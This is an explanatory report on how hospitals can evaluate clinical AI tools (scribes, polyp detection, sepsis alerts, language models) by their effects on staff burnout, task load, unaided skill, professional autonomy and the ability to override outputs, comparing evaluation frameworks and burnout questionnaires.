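# Evaluating clinical AI by its effects on staff wellbeing, skill, professional autonomy and the ability to override

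## Clinical AI tools, the staff who use them, and what an evaluation measures

A clinical AI tool is software that uses machine learning to document, detect, predict or recommend something in patient care. These tools are now common. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI, based on the American Medical Association's 2026 survey. Hospitals usually judge the tools by accuracy, patient outcomes and time saved. An evaluation can also measure how a tool affects the staff who use it: whether it wears them out or relieves them, whether they can still do the task without it, how much say they keep over their own work, and whether they can reject a wrong output.

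### Four kinds of tool

An ambient AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, whereas older dictation software required the clinician to speak the note into a microphone (*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review). *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford's emergency department uses a scribe made by Microsoft. The physician records the conversation on a phone, and within minutes draft text appears in four parts of the note: history of the present illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. A further passage attests that the physician notified the patient and reviewed the draft. Physicians decide for each patient whether to use the scribe.

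Clinicians reject an AI scribe's output by editing the draft, deleting it or writing the note themselves. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with finished notes at the University of California, Irvine. One draft gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Another edit changed "due to" to "likely due to". Other edits left the meaning unchanged, such as shortening "right arm" to "R arm". The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of how much content clinicians reject, and a note may go unedited because the draft was good or because the clinician didn't read it.

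Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks suspected abnormalities on an image or live video. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look inside the bowel for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. *The AI in the room*, a surgeon's account for the Association of Surgeons of Great Britain and Ireland (ASGBI), describes software that draws a box around anything suspicious in the video as the endoscopist withdraws the camera. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on 42 US Veterans Health Administration hospitals and clinics that have such a device, GI Genius.

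When an endoscopist disagrees with a box the software has drawn around a suspected polyp, they ignore it and move on. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and devices to use, expects endoscopists to make this judgement. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) states that the software cannot replace the endoscopist's review and that the endoscopist should identify false positives. Ignoring a box needs no click, so it is easy to do but hard to count afterwards. The software can also miss a polyp, in which case there is no output to reject and the endoscopist must find the polyp unaided.

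Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician an alert, risk score or recommendation about a particular patient. Many risk alerts concern sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, describe a model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. Every hour it uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data to estimate the risk of sepsis over the next four hours. If the score passes a threshold, the nurse sees a warning and the main factors behind the score when opening the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or tests are already in progress, or that a message to the physician will follow immediately. Answering "no infection suspected" dismisses the alert and silences it for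 eight hours. The nurse can also close the chart without answering.

The San Diego team set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. Earlier work had found that only about one in five alerts is correct at that setting, so a nurse who dismisses many of them may be doing the job well. Some newer alerts act without going through the nurse. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes one that automatically calls the rapid response team, the staff who respond when an inpatient suddenly deteriorates. With this design, bedside staff can presumably disagree only after the call has gone out.

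Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can advise on diagnosis or treatment in ordinary prose. Stanford Medicine has a tool called ChatEHR that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record. One physician quoted in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) credited it with finding buried information that helped a team settle a cancer patient's diagnosis. Other models go beyond retrieving facts and propose a diagnosis. A clinician rejects such advice by choosing another plan, perhaps a different test or drug, and the record may never show that the model gave any advice.

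Checking the advice is also more work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that an endoscopist can check a box by looking at the spot inside it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis about why detection tools have helped clinicians more than language models have. It also means that a tool can save staff the work of producing an answer but require most of that work again to review it.

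### What an evaluation is, and when it happens

An evaluation compares work with the tool to work without it, on outcomes the hospital chose beforehand, so that the hospital can decide whether to buy, extend, change or remove the tool.

An evaluation can start before purchase, or before launch if the hospital built the tool itself. *Alert to Action* (2023) describes how Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, spent six months checking a sepsis model from the records company Epic against its own patients before starting a pilot. UC San Diego ran COMPOSER in "silent mode" while physicians reviewed its outputs in real time to judge how accurate and useful the alerts would be. A silent trial can't show how nurses will respond to alerts in their own work. But it is the last good time to record how exhausted staff already are and how well they do the task without the tool, because neither baseline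 can be measured once they have worked with it for a year.

In a pilot, a limited group uses the tool on real patients. UC Davis Health tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs continuously, on a bone marrow transplant unit for about a year. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses were spotting the sickest patients sooner than the device did. The hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors, and it did not adopt them. A pilot is the first chance to see how a tool affects staff, and the tool is still easy to withdraw at that stage. But where use is voluntary, enthusiasts volunteer, and their experience may not predict that of colleagues who later have no choice.

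Checks after launch usually track the software. In biweekly reviews, UC San Diego checks COMPOSER's sensitivity and the share of its alerts that are correct, and it has a plan to retrain the model if performance falls below set limits. Staff change too, probably more slowly, which is a reason to keep measuring them long after the pilot. NICE has set up a similar follow-up on a national scale. The NHS can use six CADe tools for four years while their makers gather evidence, and NICE will then decide on routine adoption. The evidence it asks for is mostly about polyps and cancers, though its committee heard that some endoscopists find the software distracting and agreed that data on their experience would be useful.

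### Telling the staff outcomes apart

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's system flagged sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. This is Hart's account, as reported by Scientific American; the hospital would not comment on a specific case.

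Hart's refusal was an override, which is a clinician's decision to reject or change an AI recommendation after seeing it. By the time Hart refused, a colleague had turned the recommendation into an order, which is harder to refuse than a recommendation on a screen. An override is correct if the recommendation was wrong for that patient and needless if it was right. The physician's choice of drug suggests that Hart's override was correct.

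Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links it to time pressure and heavy workload. AHRQ also lists automation complacency, the habit of monitoring a system poorly because it is nearly always right. The charge nurse may have been showing automation bias, but someone who simply obeys a protocol behaves the same way. The remedy would be different in that case, because a protocol can be rewritten more directly than a habit of mind.

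Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance (how well a clinician does a task with the AI switched off) caused by working with AI. An experienced nurse would be deskilled here if years of sepsis alerts had left them unable to see what the catheter implied. If a trainee never learned to see it because they relied on the software throughout training, that is never-skilling. Unlike automation bias, which can come and go with the pressure of a shift, deskilling is evident even when the tool is off and the clinician has plenty of time.

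Burnout is work-related exhaustion and detachment, which researchers measure by questionnaire. It builds up over months, so a single argument over fluids is weak evidence of it. Task load is narrower and covers the mental effort, time pressure and frustration a person reports for one task.

Professional autonomy is a clinician's control over the methods, decisions and order of their own work, which covers much more than the ability to override. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) follows Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real nurses. Susan spends a week looking for anyone on staff who can override the AI scheduling system, finds nobody and works a shift she had asked not to work. No patient recommendation is wrong, and she has nothing to override at the bedside. During the shift, a remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her in one room and sends her to another. Even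 if she agrees that the second patient needs her, she has lost control over the order of her work.

These outcomes can change independently. A nurse who is free to override may never do so, either because the alerts are good or because the nurse has stopped checking them, and the override count is zero in both cases. A nurse who overrides often may be exhausted by it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser says that its care teams still make the decisions, but even if they do, staff must spend time on every alert.

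Staff who are formally free to override a recommendation may also lack the practical ability to do so. That ability consists of the information, time, authority, means and protection needed to reject a recommendation during real work. Hart had the information because he had examined the patient, but it is less clear that he had the authority, since the argument ended only when a physician happened to overhear it.

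### Why measure what happens to staff

Staff outcomes matter in themselves. Nurses and doctors use these tools throughout their working lives, mostly without having chosen them, and a tool that exhausts them or takes the judgment out of their work does harm even if no patient is worse off. Wells and Park argue on similar grounds that an evaluation should ask more than whether a tool meets its technical benchmarks. Hospitals already accept this principle for other equipment. They would not accept a patient hoist that injured nurses, even if it never dropped a patient.

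Effects on staff wellbeing, skill and autonomy also matter for patients, because the usual safety case for a clinical AI tool relies on a person to review its output. AHRQ calls the clinician "the final filter", and notes that this assumes people will review AI output well and consistently, which they do not always do. Human review protects patients only if the reviewer is skilled enough to recognise an error, alert enough to look for it and free to act on it.

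Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. If staff catch 40 of the errors, 10 reach patients. If fatigue or lost skill means they catch only 20, then 30 reach patients. That is three times as many, but the software's measured accuracy would still be 95%.

Experiments have found such gaps between the tool and the people using it. In one that Sánchez reviews, very experienced radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The share they rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a real product would be, so the size of the drop does not carry over to a clinic, but the result strongly suggests that expertise alone is not enough protection against bad advice. Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised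 trial with written cases, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but stronger models do not by themselves close the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well physicians perform with its help.

That 92% doesn't by itself justify dropping the human reviewer, because hospital records, unlike written cases, leave out relevant information. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Hart's objection also began with an examination of the patient.

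A better objection is that clinicians can safely lose some skills. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports on a health summit where Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System recalled his fear that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He said the technology eventually improved until many of those complications no longer called for open surgery. At the same event, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills clinicians need to retain. Evaluators have to answer that question before they measure deskilling, and the strongest case is for retaining the skills staff need to catch the tool's errors or to work through an outage.

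The interests of staff and patients can also conflict. AHRQ observes that hospitals often bring in AI to reduce clinicians' workload, and that clinicians may then review its output less carefully to get that benefit. Their task load would fall, but they might also catch fewer errors, and a hospital that measured only staff wellbeing would still record a success.

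## How evaluation frameworks cover staff outcomes

Staff usually describe problems with a tool in everyday words. A nurse says it tires people out, or a consultant worries that trainees no longer look at the scan before reading the software's findings. Hospitals can't test these concerns until someone turns them into metrics, which are quantities with an agreed way of collecting and comparing them. Published evaluation frameworks, which are structured sets of recommendations, can save hospitals some of this work, but they help much more with measuring the software than with measuring its effects on staff.

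### From a concern to a metric

An evaluator turns a concern into a metric by naming the outcome, choosing an instrument and a data source, setting a comparison, and stating what result would change the decision. Suppose a hospital has introduced an alert that warns ward nurses when a patient may be deteriorating, and the nurses say the tool tires people out.

The evaluator first names the outcome, because "tires" could mean several things. Nurses who say they dread coming to work are describing burnout, while those who say they leave one patient to check on another a dozen times a shift, usually to find nothing wrong, are describing task load. The outcome determines when to measure as well as which questionnaire to use, because task load can rise in the first week, while burnout may not appear until after a short pilot has ended. In this example, the nurses mean the interruptions, so the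 outcome is task load.

The instrument should be a task-load questionnaire whose wording and scoring other researchers have already tested. A new question, such as "Does the alert tire you?", is quicker to write, but it invites a yes, and the hospital can't compare the result with anything. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026), a proposal for evaluating AI scribes, applies a similar standard to burnout. It classes an evaluation as systematic if it used an established questionnaire, such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory, and classes an untested local survey as subjective.

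The evaluator has to decide whom to survey, when, and which records to compare with the answers. Nurses could fill in the questionnaire at the end of a shift, while they still remember it. The electronic health record's audit log, which time-stamps each user's actions, can show how many alerts each nurse opened. The evaluator needs both sources, because the log does not record tiredness and people are poor at counting their own interruptions. The evaluator should also report how many nurses replied, since those who had the worst shifts may be the least likely to stay and fill in the questionnaire.

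For the comparison, the hospital needs scores from before the launch and from similar wards that don't yet have the alert. Suppose average task load, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 45 to 60 on the alert wards and from 47 to 52 on the others over the same weeks. The increase is 15 points on the alert wards and 5 on the others, so the hospital can attribute the 10-point difference to the alert, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. If it looked only at the alert wards before and after the launch, it would attribute all 15 points to the alert, including any increase caused by a hard winter that affected every ward.

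Finally, the hospital writes down how it will respond to each possible result before it sees any. It might agree to raise the alert's threshold, so that it fires less often, if scores show a net rise of 8 points or more (a figure invented for this example), and to withdraw the alert if scores haven't come down three months later. Setting a real figure means judging how much extra effort the alert is worth. Whoever is responsible for patient safety also has to agree to the figure, because an alert with a higher threshold will miss some deteriorating patients. Without a rule set in advance, a committee can play down a large rise or exaggerate a small one, depending on whether it likes the tool.

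### What the frameworks ask hospitals to measure

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, lists what researchers should include when they publish small, early studies in which clinicians use AI decision support on real patients. Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, reviewed 32 frameworks and found DECIDE-AI unusually detailed about users. It recommends that researchers describe the clinicians who took part, test usability by established standards, and report how far clinicians agreed with the tool and whether it changed their minds. These details are useful for studying overrides, but a reporting checklist doesn't explain how to measure them. Evans and colleagues warn that researchers may use a reporting checklist as a measurement guide where no proper guide exists. Studies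 can then omit topics that the checklist leaves out.

Four later frameworks cover evaluation in more detail. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US association of health systems and technology companies, lists ten metrics for decision support, agreed by a working group. Digital Health Canada's Clinical AI Toolkit lists 38 metrics for clinical AI more generally, most with a suggested data source and a note on how the figure might mislead. *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts* (Jacob and colleagues, 2025) combines the criteria in 44 published studies into seven clusters with 28 subcriteria. Ekstrom's framework covers only AI scribes.

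The frameworks give their most practical guidance on overrides. CHAI recommends that hospitals track "safety-related overrides", the number or share of outputs that clinicians reject or modify and tag with a safety reason, such as a contraindication. It sets no benchmark and advises watching the trend. This covers the first three of the five steps and part of the fourth, but does not specify what result should change a decision. The trend is also ambiguous. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, if staff catch and tag 40 errors, the rate is 4%. If they grow tired and catch only 20, the rate falls to 2% and the tool appears to have become safer. The metric also depends on someone entering a reason. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids, objected aloud to a colleague, and an objection like that may leave no tag.

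Digital Health Canada defines the override rate as how often users choose not to follow AI recommendations, and suggests measuring it from system logs or users' reports. It cautions that logs may be incomplete and that rates vary between sites, users and groups of patients. A specialist clinic whose patients differ from those in the model's training data may override more often for good reasons, and ranking sites by override rate would penalise it.

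The toolkit interprets override rates less carefully, linking high rates to possible safety or usability problems and high acceptance to trust and a good fit with the work. But automation bias would also produce high acceptance. The toolkit's measure of text quality, typically the percentage of outputs that staff use without modification, has a similar weakness.

On wellbeing, the general frameworks mostly measure only whether people like the tool. Digital Health Canada's toolkit includes user satisfaction and ease of use, but neither burnout nor task load. A doctor can be satisfied with a scribe and still be exhausted by clinic work. The toolkit also counts hours saved, which it describes as "the time returned to the organization", but staff may not get that time back. Ekstrom cites a study of five US academic health systems in which scribes modestly reduced time in the electronic record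 while weekly visits rose slightly. Some of the saved time may therefore have gone into seeing more patients.

Scribe researchers have done better. Ekstrom's table of six published scribe evaluations lists five as systematically measuring clinician satisfaction, a category that includes burnout. (The accompanying text says that all six systematically measured time savings or satisfaction, but the table marks one "no" for both.) Follow-up was often short, though, and two of the five ran for about a month, which is little time for a change in burnout to develop or to prove lasting.

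When frameworks mention skill, they usually mean skill in using the tool. Digital Health Canada measures the percentage of intended users who have completed basic training. CHAI measures how long users take to finish a task, and treats a decrease with repeated use as a possible sign of good design and growing familiarity. Neither metric would detect that a clinician had lost the ability to do the task unaided, because that clinician could still pass the training and get faster every month.

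None of the six scribe evaluations tracked clinical reasoning over time or tested for automation bias. To fill this gap, Ekstrom proposes following trainees for years in programmes that adopt scribes and in programmes that delay adoption, with periodic tests in which everyone works without AI. Three results would count as evidence of harm: trainees write worse notes on standard cases than earlier trainees did, their diagnostic reasoning declines when the AI is withdrawn, or those who used it most score lowest at the end of training.

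The withdrawal test is the most direct of these. Earlier trainees may have differed in other ways, and weaker trainees may rely more on the tool, which would link heavy use to low scores even if the tool did no damage. The cohort studies will also take years to produce results, too late for a hospital that must decide this spring whether to renew a contract, whereas a hospital can run its own AI-off sessions much sooner.

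Professional autonomy receives the least attention. Digital Health Canada's closest metric is clinical workflow fit, which measures whether the AI disrupts existing processes. A tool can fit the workflow because it dictates the order in which nurses do their work. The hospital where Susan, the fictional nurse, works with an AI scheduling system could therefore score well on this metric.

The table below compares the four frameworks. "Method" means a framework provides at least an instrument or a data source, and "named" means it mentions the subject but provides neither.

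| Framework | Wellbeing | Skill | Override | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Absent | Absent | Method: outputs rejected or changed for a safety reason | Absent |
| Digital Health Canada | Absent; covers satisfaction | Absent; covers training completed | Method: override rate from logs or users' reports | Absent |
| Jacob and colleagues | Absent from cluster titles | Absent from cluster titles, though training is named | Absent from cluster titles | Absent from cluster titles |
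| Ekstrom | Method: established burnout questionnaires | Method: AI-off tests and trainee cohorts | Named, as automation bias | Absent from the main domains |

The row for Jacob and colleagues needs a more cautious reading than the first two. Their cluster titles include "acceptability, trust, and training" and "monitoring, governance, and accountability", but a topic missing from the titles may still appear in the 28 more specific subcriteria beneath them. They built the framework from criteria that other researchers had proposed in papers published up to July 2024. This method is good at finding what the field agrees on, but it will tend to leave out what the field has overlooked. As of 2025, they had not yet put the framework to a panel of experts or tried it in hospitals.

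No framework in the table gives a method for all four outcomes. A hospital that combined CHAI's override metric with Ekstrom's approach to burnout and skill would cover three of them, but would need to find a measure of autonomy elsewhere. It would also have to write nearly all of the decision rules itself. CHAI suggests numerical targets for some properties of the software, such as at least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines, but sets none for overrides or task time.

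### What reviews found missing

The review by Evans and colleagues shows that these gaps extend beyond the four documents. It included 32 frameworks, published up to September 2024, for developing or evaluating decision support that relies on patient data. Nine made no recommendation about healthcare staff, and five of those were reporting guidelines. The other 23 mostly treated staff as end users, though some recommended involving them as experts who could help choose a model's variables or check its predictions before launch. None recommended involving staff in monitoring a tool after launch, but only three of the 32 addressed that stage.

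Evans and colleagues set out to study the involvement of staff, which is different from measuring what happens to them. A framework could recommend that nurses help design an alert without mentioning their workload, or measure burnout without consulting any nurses. We therefore can't infer from their count of nine how many frameworks neglect wellbeing. The recommendations they found about users are more informative. These covered who the users are, how they interact with the AI, whether they accept it, what training they need, how it affects their behaviour and how to present information to them. Five frameworks addressed behaviour, though two of them only suggested studying it. A separate guide to appraising research mentioned fatigue. Loss of skill does not appear among the themes.

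There is less evidence about what hospitals do in practice, but it suggests similar gaps. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) presents a readiness checklist for the National Health Service, based on problems in real deployments. These include automation bias, uneven confidence among staff and no clear route for escalating a disagreement between a clinician and the AI. The paper applies the checklist retrospectively to two deployments. When the tools went live, information governance and procurement were relatively complete, but workforce readiness, monitoring plans and the rules for stopping a tool were less so. Two deployments are very few, and the paper does not test whether different assessors would give the same scores. Still, the last of the five steps should prevent a tool from going live without a stop rule.

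*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a systematic review, reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored their AI after implementation in 2024. Most of those hospitals had no continuous check for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practices change. Drift is a software problem that vendors and data scientists have worried about for years, so hospitals that don't track it are unlikely to be tracking whether their nurses can still spot sepsis without AI.

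*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's blog post from November 2026, describes a review of 12 deployment studies in which nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The post does not name the review, so the finding is second-hand and weak evidence. It also covers only what researchers reported, and a hospital may have an oversight committee that the paper didn't mention. The post's title goes well beyond this finding. The narrower claim that published studies rarely describe clinicians' role after launch is consistent with what Evans and colleagues found in the guidance.

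### Whether more metrics are worth it

Hospitals' first reason for not measuring more is money. Someone has to choose the questionnaires, extract the logs, follow up on missing replies and analyse the results, and Ekstrom concedes that academic centres are more likely than community hospitals to have the necessary statisticians. A small hospital might reasonably prefer to spend the money on another nurse.

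Surveys also take up staff time. If 2,000 clinicians spend ten minutes on a questionnaire every three months, they give up about 1,300 hours a year. People who receive too many surveys stop answering them, and the results then describe only those who still respond. Evans and colleagues raise the same worry about asking clinicians to report problems with AI tools, because clinicians already have other reporting systems to use.

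Delay can also hurt patients. If the automatic calls to rapid response teams that Xi studied do prevent deaths, patients may die while a hospital spends an extra six months refining its staff survey before switching them on. Software also changes quickly, so a slow evaluation may end up assessing a version that nobody uses any more. Jacob and colleagues accept this point and call for flexible, fast-tracked assessment and better training for the people who carry it out.

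Another objection is statistical. A hospital that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive when the tool changes nothing. Real outcomes overlap, so the chance would usually be lower, but a long list of metrics still lets both enthusiasts and sceptics find results that support their view.

These arguments are good against long lists but weaker against a short one. Digital Health Canada sorts its metrics into minimum, expanded and advanced tiers according to how much data and analysis a hospital can manage, and it puts the override rate in the minimum tier. The principle is sound, but 20 metrics is a lot for a minimum tier, and none of them covers burnout, unaided skill or autonomy. A hospital could shorten the list and cover more by replacing a few overlapping items, such as satisfaction, ease of use and thumbs-up ratings, with a smaller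 number of measures for the missing outcomes.

Ekstrom shows that a useful evaluation can start small. To check whether scribes affect communication with patients, the basic version of the proposal adds one question to a survey that patients already receive and compares each clinic's results before and after the launch. A more ambitious version, for hospitals that can afford it, includes visit-level questionnaires and staggered rollouts. The same approach works for staff. Adding one tested burnout question to the existing staff survey would take 2,000 clinicians about 67 hours a year in total if each spent half a minute on it every quarter. The hospital could use the answers to decide when to investigate a rise in burnout, though a single question can't explain the cause.

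A core set might therefore consist of one short measure for each outcome: a burnout question, an occasional AI-off session, an expert review of a sample of accepted and overridden recommendations, and a few questions about control over work. The burnout and autonomy questions need not delay a launch, because staff can answer them during the silent trial that a careful hospital runs anyway. AI-off sessions take more effort, because clinicians have to set aside time for them and somebody has to mark the results, so it makes sense to reserve them for the skills that clinicians most need to retain.

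The last of the five steps can also keep the list of metrics short. If nobody can say what result on a metric would lead the hospital to change, restrict or withdraw the tool, the hospital can leave that metric out, and staff won't have to fill in a questionnaire for it.

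## Measuring burnout and workload

Researchers have studied burnout and workload more than any other effect of clinical AI on staff, though mostly in doctors who use AI scribes. They use questionnaires to measure how clinicians feel and audit logs to measure how long clinicians spend at the screen. How researchers score either measure can double or halve a tool's apparent benefit.

### The burnout questionnaires

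The Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI) has long been the standard measure of burnout. Its version for health and social care has 22 statements about emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation (a callous or impersonal attitude towards patients) and personal accomplishment. People rate how often they have each feeling, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). Studies of doctors usually class someone as burned out if they score at least 27 out of 54 for exhaustion or at least 10 out of 30 for depersonalisation.

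The Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI) suits a national survey better than a pilot. Trockel, Bohman and colleagues (2017), in *A Brief Instrument to Assess Both Burnout and Professional Fulfillment in Physicians*, point out that its answers can reflect feelings from up to a year ago. A doctor who fills it in after six weeks with an AI scribe is still partly describing work without one. Trockel and colleagues developed the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index (PFI) to detect quicker changes. It asks about the past two weeks and takes less than three minutes.

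The PFI has 16 items. Four cover work exhaustion: physical exhaustion, emotional exhaustion, lack of enthusiasm, and dread of the work ahead. Six cover interpersonal disengagement, such as feeling less empathetic with patients or less connected with colleagues. The other six cover fulfilment, such as whether work feels meaningful. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, and each scale's score is the mean of its items. A person counts as burned out if the ten exhaustion and disengagement items average 1.33 or more, and as professionally fulfilled if the fulfilment items average 3 or more.

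The 1.33 cutoff is a statistical convenience, not a diagnostic threshold. Trockel and colleagues gave 250 doctors at an academic hospital the PFI and older burnout measures, including the MBI, then looked for the PFI score that best reproduced the older classifications. The 1.33 cutoff correctly classified 72% of the doctors who were burned out according to the MBI and 84% of the rest. Three-quarters of the sample were still in training, and none were nurses.

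The shortest measure is a single question with five answers, ranging from enjoying work with no symptoms to feeling completely burned out. Anyone who picks the third answer (definitely burning out, with at least one symptom) or a worse one counts as burned out. The question is also part of the Mini-Z 2.0, a ten-item survey scored from 10 to 50, where higher is better. The other items cover job satisfaction, stress, control over workload, shared values with leaders, teamwork, pace, and the burden of the electronic record at work and at home. Its developers treat a total of 40 or more as the sign of a joyful workplace. *A systematic review and meta analysis on burnout in physicians* describes a version with twelve items, so a total is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports which version staff completed.

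The Mini-Z covers so much that its total can hide the effect of a tool that changes only one part of the job. A digital scribe, for example, can't do much about teamwork or the values of hospital leaders, which the Mini-Z also measures. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review, describes a cancer centre where clinicians' rating of their time for documentation rose from 2.1 to 3.6 out of 5 with a scribe. The Mini-Z total rose from 33.3 to 35.9, but that change was not statistically significant.

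The 250 doctors in the PFI study also show how much the burnout rate depends on the measure:

| Measure | Who counts as burned out | Share of the 250 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Full MBI | High exhaustion or high depersonalisation | 49% |
| Two questions from the MBI | Frequent exhaustion or frequent callousness | 41% |
| PFI | Mean of ten items at 1.33 or more | 39% |
| Single question | Third answer or worse | 32% |

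A hospital that measured burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI) before launching an AI tool and with a single question afterwards could report a 17-point fall in burnout even if nobody felt any different.

### How a cut-off exaggerates change

Suppose a doctor's answers to the ten burnout items on the PFI add up to 14. The mean is 1.4, above the cutoff of 1.33, so the doctor counts as burned out. If the doctor answers one item one step lower a month later, the total drops to 13 and the mean to 1.3, and the doctor no longer counts as burned out. For anyone who answers all ten items, the cutoff therefore falls between totals of 13 and 14.

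In a group of 100 doctors, 50 might score above the cut-off for burnout, 20 of them with a total of exactly 14. If each of those 20 lowers one answer by one step and nobody else changes, the burnout rate falls from 50% to 30%, but the group's mean score falls by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 4. A cut-off can also hide a real improvement, because a doctor whose total drops from 35 to 20 is much better off but still counts as burned out.

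Many real scores also lie close to the burnout cutoff, though they are less neatly bunched. The 250 doctors had a mean score of 1.18 and a standard deviation of 0.70. If scores follow a bell curve with those values, the change in the burnout rate is roughly 0.56 times the change in the mean, so a fall of 0.1 in the mean moves five or six in every hundred doctors below the cutoff.

Scores also vary by chance. When Trockel and colleagues repeated the PFI after two to three weeks, the burnout scores of doctors whose sleep problems had stayed stable correlated at 0.80. That implies a typical error of 0.70 × √(1 − 0.80), or about 0.3 points, in a single score. A doctor with a total of 14 could easily score 11 or 17 on another day. These errors mostly cancel out across a whole workforce, but not if people join a pilot because they are having a bad month. Many of them would have felt better by the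 next survey anyway. Evaluators should therefore report the change in the mean first and add the percentage above the cutoff as a supplement.

### Measuring task load

Most task-load questionnaires derive from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they performed. The four-item physician version omits frustration and performance because they overlap with burnout. Each item is scored from 0 to 100, so the maximum total is 400. A doctor who answers 70 for mental demand, 20 for physical demand, 80 for time pressure and 70 for effort has a total of 240, or an average of 60.

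*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) shortened it further by dropping physical demand, and asked only about notes, for example "How mentally demanding is it to write your notes". This is a sensitive way to detect what a scribe does. But note-writing could become much easier while the day stays just as hard overall, so it's worth asking about the whole shift too.

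*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites 10 points out of 100 as the smallest difference that matters. On the four-item total, that would be 40 points out of 400.

### What the audit log adds

Software calculates time in notes from the audit log by adding up the intervals between a clinician's actions while a note is open, and it stops counting after a set period of inactivity. It calculates inbox time the same way for messages and test results. After-hours work, which researchers often call "work outside work", is the total time for all activity outside scheduled hours.

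Clinicians work different hours, so the American Medical Association recommends converting these figures to an eight-hour day:

adjusted time = recorded time × 8 ÷ scheduled hours

A doctor who spends 60 minutes on notes around a five-hour clinic has an adjusted time of 96 minutes. The formula gives misleading results when scheduled hours are very short. For example, it converts 30 minutes of notes around a half-hour clinic to eight hours.

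This kind of distortion affected a trial in Wisconsin. Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the conversion to an eight-hour day had created artificial outliers. The first estimate was that a scribe cut after-hours work by 0.50 hours a day. When they left out the highest 3% of daily observations, the estimate fell to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for time in notes barely changed. Anyone using after-hours figures should decide how to handle extreme days before seeing the results.

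The log can also omit work. In the six health systems that Olson and colleagues studied, clinicians reviewed and edited the scribe's drafts in the vendor's portal before the text entered the record. A hospital that measured only time spent in the record could count that editing as time saved.

Logged time is a more reliable measure than clinicians' estimates. In a TechTarget report on an AI tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries, more than 65% of clinicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

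### Randomised trials of scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial of 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA, who were randomly assigned to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. Physicians given a scribe used it in only about a third of visits, so the results describe the effect of having access to a scribe rather than of using one at every visit.

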